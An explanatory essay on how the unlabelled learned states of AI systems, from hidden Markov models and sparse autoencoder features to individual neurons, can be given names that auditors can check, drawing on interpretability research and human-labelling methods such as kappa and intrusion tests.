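# Naming the learned states of an AI system so that people can audit it

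## Why learned states have numbers and no names

An AI system that learns without supervision receives data without labels that identify which pictures contain a dog or which sentences are threats. Its training algorithm looks for regularities in the data, usually by predicting the next piece or a missing one, and stores the results in internal units. A unit may be a node in a graph, a cluster of similar inputs or a pattern of activity in a neural network. Here, a *state* is any such unit that can be active or inactive. Researchers call a state latent, or hidden, when the algorithm had to infer it because it does not appear in the data.

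Every learned state has a number because the software needs an address for it, but it has no name, meaning a word or short description that a human reader could use. This is a problem for auditors, who inspect a system's internals or behaviour to find out whether it is safe or does what its makers say. An auditor might see that state 4,051 is active and state 12 is inactive, but has to work out what those states stand for before asking anything about safety.

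### A model with two hidden states

The hidden Markov model, a standard tool for sequences since the 1960s, is a simple model that shows why learned states lack names. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) defines it by four things: a number of hidden states, the probability π of starting in each, a matrix A of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix B of probabilities that each state produces each possible observation. At every step the process is in one state, emits an observation and moves on, and an outsider sees only the observations.

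Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has one range sensor, which reports "clear" or "blocked" once a second. A two-state model of its log might come out like this (the figures are invented):

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting here | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of reading "clear" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability of reading "blocked" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of moving to state 1 next | 0.9 | 0.3 |
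| Probability of moving to state 2 next | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Most people who look at this table will want to call state 1 "open corridor" and state 2 "something in the way". Those names come from the reader, because the usual training method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, adjusts the figures only to make the recorded readings as probable as possible.

Four paths through the hidden states could have produced the readings "clear, blocked", and the model adds up their probabilities. Staying in state 1 contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0648. Moving from state 1 to state 2 contributes 0.0576, moving from state 2 to state 1 contributes 0.0012, and staying in state 2 contributes 0.0224. The total is 0.146. Swapping the two states' numbers gives everything in the column for state 1 to state 2 and the reverse, with the moves renumbered to match. The same four products then appear in a different order, so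 the total is still 0.146.

This holds for any sequence and any number of states. The probability of a sequence of readings w₁, w₂, … is the sum, over every possible path q₁, q₂, … of hidden states, of

π(q₁) · B(q₁, w₁) · A(q₁, q₂) · B(q₂, w₂) · …

Renumbering the states only reorders the terms of the sum, so a model with ten states has 3,628,800 numberings that fit any amount of data equally well. Statisticians call this label switching, as *Clustering risk in Non-parametric Hidden Markov and I.I.D. Models* (2023) notes. The role each state gets depends on accidents such as the random starting point of the training run, so a second run on the same log may give state 2 the role that state 1 had in the first.

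Researchers can assign the numbers by a fixed rule. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* (2014), which models recordings of neurons, renumbers the states in the order in which they first appear. This removes the ambiguity, but a reader who knows that a state was the third to appear in the recording still doesn't know what it stands for. Even a perfectly stable number would not be a name, because the training objective never compares a state with a word.

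The *role* of a state is much less arbitrary than its number. Whatever its number, one of the robot's two states produces "blocked" four times out of five and tends to last. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that the distribution of three consecutive observations generally determines the whole model, except for which label each state gets, so there is usually something definite to name. But as Zubia and Jansen explain, some models differ internally and still have exactly the same output probabilities, and it is computationally hard to tell whether a given model has such an equivalent. Two systems with identical predictions may therefore need different sets of names.

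### Why a state cannot borrow the name of what it sees

In useful models, several states share an observation, so naming each state after the observation it usually emits, such as "blocked", would give different states the same name.

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) presents a hidden Markov model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Each observation has several hidden states, called clones, which all produce that same observation and differ only in what comes before and after them. If an observation D leads to E after A or B, but to F after C, the model can use one clone of D after A or B and another after C. In a room with a uniform interior, the model learned four clones for each location, one for each direction the agent could face, although its inputs included neither location nor direction. In *Schema-based active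 inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), a model of the same type learned a map of 105 locations from tiles in only six colours. "Red tile" would not work as a name for one of those locations, because well over a dozen of them may share it.

In these experiments, the researchers name the states using a map of the true places. Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, never show their model the true places during training. Afterwards they match each state to the place where it was most often active and score its purity, which is the share of its active moments that fell in that place. Raju and colleagues call reading a state as a location "purely an interpretive convenience for the experimenter". The agent cannot match states to locations itself, and it navigates without doing so. The states of a system that has learned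 about the world at large are harder to name, since nobody has a reference map to check them against.

### Clusters, Bayes nets and sparse autoencoders

Other kinds of learned state also have numbers but no names. A clustering algorithm is roughly a hidden Markov model without memory, because it sorts each input into a group based on that input alone. The image-processing part of the model by Nikzad and colleagues works similarly. It turns each image into a list of numbers, compares the list with every entry in a learned codebook, and gives the image the number of the nearest entry.

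A Bayes net is a graph in which nodes are variables and arrows show how the probability of one depends on others. Many nodes can be active at once, whereas a hidden Markov model is in one state at a time. When doctors and statisticians draw a Bayes net by hand, they first label the nodes with names such as "smoker" and "cough", then estimate the probabilities. If an algorithm learns the nodes as well, nobody has given them names.

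Neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, add a complication. Their activations, the numbers inside the network at a given moment, form a list with thousands of entries, and a single entry is often polysemantic, which means that it responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list x as a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

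f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep the rebuilt list x̂ close to x, with a penalty on the total size of f that pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of f is called a *feature*, and the hope is that a feature responds to one thing where a raw entry responded to five. Swapping two features, together with their rows in W, their entries in b and their columns in V, leaves x̂ and the penalty unchanged, so a feature's number doesn't indicate what it responds to. The autoencoder may well produce states that are easier to name, but somebody still has to name them.

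### Ten million nodes

How much this matters for safety depends partly on what sort of AI one expects. Steven Byrnes studies the safety of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan by the same principles as the human brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of his introductory series, he argues that such an AGI would build its world model from nothing. The world model is the part that stores how the world works and predicts what comes next. It would hold an enormous number of entries, from the usual colour of tyres to tricks nobody could put into words for solving a type of mathematical problem. None would come with a human label, because no person would have entered them.

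In a discussion below Byrnes's essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a commenter, Valentin Forch, proposed training a brain-like system, discarding the part that chooses actions, and using the world model with conventional planning software. The hard part would then be making the model's representation of the world intelligible. Byrnes asked him to imagine the world model as something like a Bayes net but more elaborate, with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. One connection runs from node 1984357 to node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. It means, roughly, that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody knows this. A plan made with this model would be a list of a few thousand node numbers.

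Byrnes asked how anyone could tell whether such a plan would kill 200 million people. He added that a person consults this sort of model perhaps five times a second, and edits it as often. That is 18,000 consultations an hour, far too many for a human to inspect one by one. The edits also mean that a name may become inaccurate as the system learns. In this example, the auditor can read every node and every strength to five decimal places and still cannot understand the plan.

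Forch accepted that somebody would have to work out what the states mean, but expected the job to be manageable. He thought the world model would hold states and actions, and a separate procedure would search over them to produce the plan. He expected far fewer than a hundred high-level states to be active at any moment, reasoning from how few things a person can imagine at once. He suggested identifying the high-level states by checking which ones stay the same when the input changes slightly. He thought this would be easier than the work Anthropic now does on its language models, and that an audit could be slow because a system that passed could afterwards run at full speed.

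Both men are guessing at the numbers, and their guesses are about different quantities. If Forch is right, reading any one moment takes a few dozen names instead of a few thousand. An auditor could still need many more over a whole audit, because different states will be active at the next moment. The total depends on how many distinct states turn up, and for a system meant to act in the open world, that could be a large part of the ten million. His stability test would find robust states, but a robust state can be as hard to put into words as a fragile one.

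Byrnes calls the comparison with language models a "red herring". He added a section on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, to his revised series after meeting people who thought it would solve the problem of brain-like AGI safety, according to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He argues that even if a brain-like model were easier to interpret, some entries might be hard to describe, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming. People would still have millions of entries to inspect, and a firm that kept stopping to inspect its system might lose to one that did not. He supports interpretability as one part of a plan but objects to relying on it alone.

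### What a readable world model would be good for

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the most ambitious case for trying to name learned states anyway. It argues that being able to read and edit an AI's world model would be enough to align the system, meaning to make it pursue what people intend, even if its goals and plans stayed opaque. The things people care about are abstract, and training signals tend to capture shallow stand-ins for them, such as what a camera records. With a readable world model, engineers could find the states that represent the thing itself and use them to define the target. They could then retrain the system towards that target, or keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it.

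The argument depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners converge on much the same concepts because of how the world is structured. It also assumes that a world model stores its contents in a consistent format, which would let people decode it all at once. Evidence from present systems is mixed, as the essay acknowledges. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers about the tower reflected the edit, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. One would expect it to do so if all its facts about Rome were stored in one place. The essay responds that a unified world model may form only in more capable systems. This is possible, but it means the case depends on systems that nobody can examine yet.

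Still, the proposal shows that people want names for two different tasks. Sometimes the auditor starts with a concept, such as deception or "a person is nearby", and needs to find the states that represent it. Byrnes raises the same problem for the brain in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025). He asks how an inborn circuit could react to an acquaintance's insult when the neurons that represent the acquaintance and the insult took on those roles only during a lifetime of learning. One answer is to train a detector for each concept of interest on labelled examples. At other times the auditor starts with an active state and needs to know what it means.

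A state can be easy to read but bad for finding things, or the reverse. If a state responds only to people in red coats, an auditor who sees it active can conclude that a person is present, but an auditor who uses it to find people will miss nearly all of them. If a state responds to every person and also to every coat stand, an auditor can use it to find people very well, but can't tell from the state alone whether it is responding to a person or a coat stand.

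### What anyone can learn about a state

When a state has no label, people can learn about it from the inputs that activate it, the effects of altering it, and its connections to other states. The hippocampus model of Raju and colleagues is small enough to show all three kinds of evidence.

To see what activates a clone, an experimenter marks on a floor plan where the agent was each time the clone was active. The marks often cluster in one spot, which suggests a name. But the plan shows only what the experimenter thought to record. In the room where each location had four clones, one per heading, a plan that left out heading would suggest the same name for all four clones at a location.

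Altering states shows what they do. If researchers clamp the clones for a remembered sight, holding them active as the goal, the model works out a sequence of actions that leads there. If a corridor is blocked and they cut the matching connection in the graph, the model plans routes around the obstacle. Results like these are evidence that a state plays a part in navigation, which marking states on a floor plan cannot establish. They are weaker evidence of what the state stands for, since a state for "the kitchen" and a state for "the smell of coffee" might send the agent down the same corridor.

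Connections show a state's place among the others, and Raju and colleagues think they give the better reading of it. In their view, a clone responds to the sequence of observations that leads up to a location, and the location is a by-product. But the link between nodes 1984357 and 9238572 is uninformative until somebody has named one of them. A named state can help people name the states linked to it, but the first names have to come from the edges of the system, where states connect directly to inputs and actions that people already have words for.

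### State 17

We can illustrate these problems further by giving the delivery robot a camera and a world model with a few hundred learned states. Its engineers look at the camera frames on which one of these, state 17, is most active. Every frame shows someone standing in a doorway, so they name the state "person in a doorway". The other evidence fits this name. State 17 has strong links to the states that come just before the robot slows down, and the robot brakes when the engineers force state 17 on in an empty corridor.

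State 17 is also active in front of a life-size poster in the lobby and beside the lifts, where a tall mirror reflects people standing somewhere else. An auditor who reads the log using the engineers' name for the state will conclude that the robot met a person in the lobby at six every morning, when the building was empty.

The right replacement for the old name is not obvious. A doorway, a poster and a mirror can each show an upright human figure inside a rectangular frame, so state 17 may stand for that one pattern, which the old name described too narrowly. Or it may respond to three things that are unrelated in the rest of the robot's model, and then any short name will mislead somebody.

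## Deciding whether a state can be given a name

If state 17 responds to three unrelated things, no short name will fit it, and an engineer would waste time trying better wordings. So it makes sense to check whether a state can be named before trying to name it. The state must have one meaning, it must reflect something in the system or its data rather than just an accident of one training run, and people must have a concept that matches it or be able to learn one. Researchers have tested each of these conditions on language models, image models or a chess program, though nobody can yet test them on a brain-like AGI.

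### One state, several meanings

The best-known polysemantic state is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. (A neuron is a single unit in a network's hidden layers, so its activation is one entry in the list.) The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A list of a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand directions exactly at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so. According to the hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

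If a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, those directions are the things to name, and sparse autoencoders are a way to find them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used them to extract features from a small one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, including one that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

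An autoencoder doesn't settle how finely to divide things up, though. Its designers choose the number of features, and with a larger number, a feature for mathematics tends to give way to one for algebra, one for geometry and so on. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a small case in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to words beginning with a lower-case l and another to words beginning with a capital L. To detect splits, they train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to recognise words with a given first letter. The probe may use one feature at first, then two, then three. If an extra feature raises its F1 score by more than 0.03, they count a split. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the right words and raises few false alarms.)

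Splitting is fairly harmless for naming, because each half can have an accurate name. An auditor who wants to find every L-word only needs to know that there are two features to watch.

*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem. In the same language model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature, number 6510, that seems to fit the name "starts with S". It detects S-words with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on the word "short", although the model can spell "short" and a probe on the raw activations classifies the word correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, carries the missing information. Its component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Switching off feature 1085 hurt the model's ability to give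 the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, switching it off made no significant difference.

The cause is the penalty on the total strength of the features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles. An autoencoder with one feature for each needs both at strength 1 to rebuild the activations for the word "short", for a total of 2. A single feature halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations at strength √2 (about 1.41). Training favours the smaller total, which leaves the "starts with S" feature inactive on this word. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with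 feature 0, the learned state for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in those with more features or stronger sparsity. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases where the main features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly took over.

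An engineer who names a state from its activating examples can't notice absorption, because the exceptions are inputs that don't activate the state. Engineers can catch it by training a probe for the proposed concept and looking at the inputs that the probe detects but that don't activate the state. *SAEBench* (2025) includes this check in a standard set of tests for autoencoders, using words' first letters as the concepts, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts. First letters are an easy case because anyone can label a word by its spelling, whereas nobody has a complete list of deceptions to check a "deception" feature against. The mechanism of absorption suggests that such a feature would miss any specific kind of deception that is common enough to have a feature of its own.

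### The same data, a different random seed

The exceptions to the label "starts with S" depend on which narrower features the autoencoder happened to learn. It is unclear how much else about a set of states is due to chance.

In theory, it could be nearly everything. Suppose an algorithm learns from pictures of a disc whose size and brightness vary independently, each along a standard bell curve. Call the two quantities z₁ and z₂, and define two new ones:

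u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The quantity u₁ is high for big bright discs, and u₂ is high for big dim ones. Like size and brightness, they follow standard bell curves, are independent of each other, and together determine the picture completely. So a model whose states are u₁ and u₂ fits any collection of pictures as well as one whose states are size and brightness, but "size" is the wrong name for both u₁ and u₂. This is worse than label switching in hidden Markov models, where only the numbering of the states changes and their roles stay the same.

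Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is general. For any two or more independent factors that vary continuously, there are infinitely many such remixings, so unsupervised learning can't recover the true factors without assumptions about both the model and the data. Consistent with the theorem, when they tested the leading methods of the time, they saw no way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of how well a model separates the factors don't always agree.

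The theorem still allows learning *with* assumptions, such as sparsity. If nearly all discs were standard, and the rest were unusual in size or brightness but seldom both, then an unusually large disc would need one active state in the size-and-brightness model and two in the remixed one, so the penalty in a sparse autoencoder would favour the size-and-brightness model. Whether this is enough in a real network needs to be tested, and the obvious test is to train the autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights.

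Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features from two training runs one to one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means the two features point in the same direction. The share was 42% of about 32,000 features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one run.

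Many of these unshared features looked easy to name. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its name predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other run responded to odd groups of characters inside longer words. So a convincing name is poor evidence that a state would appear again in another run, and a search may find no feature for a concept only because the seed was unlucky.

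Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2, an old and small language model. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The likely reasons these figures are higher than the earlier ones are that the networks are different, the dictionaries are smaller, and Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the number of features grows, so their lower figures are probably the better guide for auditing a large model.

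Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. The figures above are for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. With the penalty on total size instead, 81% of the GPT-2 features were stable, but the autoencoder rebuilt the activations less accurately. With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features mostly respond to surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and removing them barely changes GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that each run's unstable features, taken together, span much the same region of activation space. The runs seem to divide this region differently, much as the two disc models did. In an artificial data set, they confined 20 of 100 true features to a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other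 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

If a feature recurs across seeds, it is worth an auditor's effort to name it. If it doesn't, it may be better to describe the whole region than to name one arbitrary slice of it. Ignoring unstable features altogether seems riskier, because a feature with a small average effect on ordinary text could still have a large effect in a rare situation. Recurrence doesn't guarantee a good name, since feature 6510 could recur in every run and still be inactive on "short" each time.

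The test means something different for states that belong to the system itself. An autoencoder feature that appears in only one run may be a by-product of the tool. The delivery robot, however, uses the nodes in its world model to predict what comes next, so a node can't be a by-product of the tool even if a second robot trained on the same log would lack it. In that case, the node's name won't carry over to the second robot.

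### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Splitting, absorption and disagreement between seeds arise partly because a second network sits between the auditor and the system. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this second network is usually unnecessary. He had earlier helped convince the field that neurons were hopelessly tangled, but he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), for instance, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. State 17 may be a similar case.

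The essay's strongest figures concern the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with the architectural improvements that later networks adopted, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If networks combined unrelated concepts when they ran out of neurons, many neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to arbitrary mixtures. This is good evidence that superposition doesn't explain InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons, though it comes only from image models.

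His figures for language models are preliminary. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

A lot depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. He describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining mixtures. It explains why one neuron detects all three, but someone reading an audit log needs to know which inputs could have activated the neuron, and the name "do it yourself" would be misleading when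 the neuron was responding to the letters.

The follow-up work mostly supports him on individual neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a newer Qwen model and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, while "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". Their written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some of the features that researchers extract with a second network may also just be individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs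 and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer instead of rebuilding its activations, are active on nearly the same words as a single neuron.

Critics mostly dispute how much progress this represents. Newsroom America reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

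The number of neurons an auditor would have to read also matters. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models. Within a family, larger models need more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. By comparison, the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 active features per token. That figure covers a single layer and an imperfect reconstruction, but the difference is still very large.

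The original reason for splitting networks into features, that neurons have no readable meaning, now looks much weaker than it did in 2023. But features still give a shorter description of the network at any one moment, and they bring together concepts that the network spreads across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though those neurons are mostly readable and related to the fact. When naming states, it is probably sensible to try the system's own units first and split them only where no single description fits.

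Cammarata's results are mildly good news for a brain-like AGI because they suggest that a learning system can develop nameable units without anyone designing it to. However, they don't reduce the number of nodes below Byrnes's ten million.

### Concepts without a word

A state can have one meaning and recur in every run but still have no name, because no person has ever had the concept. The best-studied case is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its activations and selected those that seemed missing from human play and that another network could learn from examples. For each concept, they chose prototype positions, in which the concept guides the best move.

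Four top grandmasters first tried to solve such positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. They learned from puzzles, with no verbal explanation of the concepts. The players' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, but Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) notes that it is hard to judge how completely.

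Four players are a small sample, and they were among the people best prepared to learn a new chess idea. Still, the result suggests that a person can learn a concept, and even act on it, without being able to put it into words. An auditor could test for this with any state by showing people inputs that activate it, then asking them to pick out new inputs that will also activate it. If they succeed, the concept is learnable and lacks only a name.

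*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining new words for these states. It argues that when researchers give a state an existing name, they usually attach a human concept to a machine concept that only overlaps with it. A new word avoids that false match, but it has to be general enough for people to use often and specific enough to tell them something, as "doomscrolling" is. The essay acknowledges that a new word only lets people refer to a concept, and that they still have to learn what it means. A coined name in an audit log is therefore useful only to readers who have studied the examples it is based on.

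In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a concept such as flattery or wrong answers. They then ask the model what the word means. To check the answer, they replace the word in a prompt with the model's description and see whether the description has the same effect on the model's behaviour. So far, people have mostly chosen the concept first, whereas an audit would start with an unlabelled state and train the word on examples that activate it.

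The check can also pass a word that people would not understand. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, a later paper on the method, describes a case where the new word stood for single-sentence answers. The model offered "lack" as a synonym, and when the researchers asked it to "give me a lack answer", its replies became much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" passed the check, but an auditor who found it in a log would not guess that it meant a short answer.

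## Naming states by hand

The simplest way to name a state is for a person to look at inputs that activate it and write down what they have in common. This takes minutes per state, so it is impractical for ten million states, but people's judgements are still needed to check faster methods. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, accept a language model's judgements only as far as they match people's. Researchers who study documents, brain scans and animal behaviour have also named learned states by hand for years, and have recorded much about how it goes wrong.

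### How to name one state

The engineers who named state 17 looked only at the camera frames that activated it most strongly. It would have been better to sort all the frames that activated it by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles) and look at a few from each. None of the strongest frames showed the lobby poster or the mirror by the lifts, so the engineers could have found them only among the weaker ones.

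A feature is harder to interpret from passages that activate it weakly. Paulo and Belrose looked at five short passages at a time, four of which activated a feature from a small language model, and tried to pick out the fifth. Over 56 features they were right 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With passages from the strongest deciles of activation, they were right 78% of the time. They tested only themselves, so outsiders might do worse.

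In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When four came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, a language model found the odd one 51% of the time. So the weak passages often differ from the strong ones, either because the feature tracks the degree of some property or because it also responds to something else. A name based only on the strongest passages would leave this out.

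The next step is to write down a guess before seeing anybody else's, because a plausible machine-written name can sway even experts. People's own guesses are biased too. *Why do we need new methods to analyze the behavior of animals in the lab?* notes that people labelling animal behaviour nearly always pick out units they already have words for. It may help to describe what the examples look like ("upright figure, dark border on both sides") before deciding what they are.

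Then the engineer should try to prove the guess wrong. For state 17, that means looking for frames where the state is active but no person is in a doorway, and frames where a person is in a doorway but the state is inactive. Near misses, such as an empty doorway, a person in an open corridor or a coat stand in a doorway, are more informative than random frames, which are little use because almost any name separates a person in a doorway from a bare wall.

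Near misses are also a good way to test a finished name. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people read a feature's name and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated it. With the best set of names, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing. A language model wrote those names, but the test works equally well on names written by hand.

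The written name should include its scope. After sampling four frames from each decile, an engineer might write (with invented figures): "Upright human figure inside a rectangular frame, whether real, printed or reflected. Fits 37 of 40 frames; all three misfits are among the 12 weakest. Inactive for people in open corridors. Office camera, March." A log can shorten this to "framed figure" if the full entry is easy to look up. "No name found" must also be an acceptable answer, or people will invent names for states that have none.

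Finally, a second person should repeat the work on fresh examples without seeing the first name. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) did part of this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, their raters wrote an explanation if they could find one and marked the feature as interpretable, uninterpretable or "maybe". They didn't know which of two kinds of autoencoder the feature came from, so they couldn't favour the new design. But each rater had different features, so the study can't show whether two people would have given the same answer.

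### Agreement beyond chance

When two people do judge the same states, the share of judgements on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose they each decide whether 100 states can be named (the figures are invented):

| | Second person: yes | Second person: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: yes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First person: no | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 states, which sounds good. But both say yes 90% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered without looking. By chance, both would say yes to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of states and no to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

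κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each person had said yes to half the states and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. The value in the table is low because each person rejected ten states as impossible to name, and only four of those were the same.

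Kappa measures agreement on a fixed set of answers, but names are free text, so somebody must first decide whether "person in a doorway" and "human at an entrance" count as the same name, preferably without knowing who wrote each one. Agreement also does not make a name correct. Two engineers who saw only the strongest frames for state 17 would both wrongly name it "person in a doorway".

### Finding the intruder

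The test that Paulo and Belrose used on features comes from research on topic models. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection of documents into numbered topics, each with a probability for every word. It also estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. People usually name a topic by reading its most probable words.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests of whether topics make sense to people, neither of which requires anyone to write a name. In *word intrusion*, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and tries to pick out the intruder. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so it doesn't stand out just for being rare. The score is the share of people who find it. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal",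 "republican" and "taxis". Seven out of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the model's top words for the topic, so naming the topic "Congress" would ignore part of what the model had learned.

*Topic intrusion* tests whether the model assigns topics to documents as a person would. People see the title and opening sentences of a document with four topics, three of which the model considers prominent in it, and choose the one that doesn't belong. The score for each answer is

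log(share of the document the model gives to the true intruder / share it gives to the topic the person chose)

If the person picks the true intruder, the score is log 1 = 0, normally the best possible. If the true intruder has a share of 0.001 and the person picks a topic with a share of 0.1, the score is log 0.01, or about −4.6. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored badly. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) points out that, under this formula, a useless model that gives every topic nearly the same share of every document will score close to 0 whatever people choose.

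Chang and colleagues paid online workers to take both tests on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics. They also measured how well each model predicted the words of documents it had not been trained on. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best but did worst on the human tests. Overall, models that predicted better tended to have less readable topics.

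Part of this may come from the word test itself. As Chang and colleagues note, an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot, and the correlated model has more closely related topics. The models were also tiny by current standards. In Cammarata's retrained image network, by contrast, the architectural improvements made the neurons easier to read. So there is probably no general rule that better predictors are less readable, but a system that predicts well may still have states that are hard to name.

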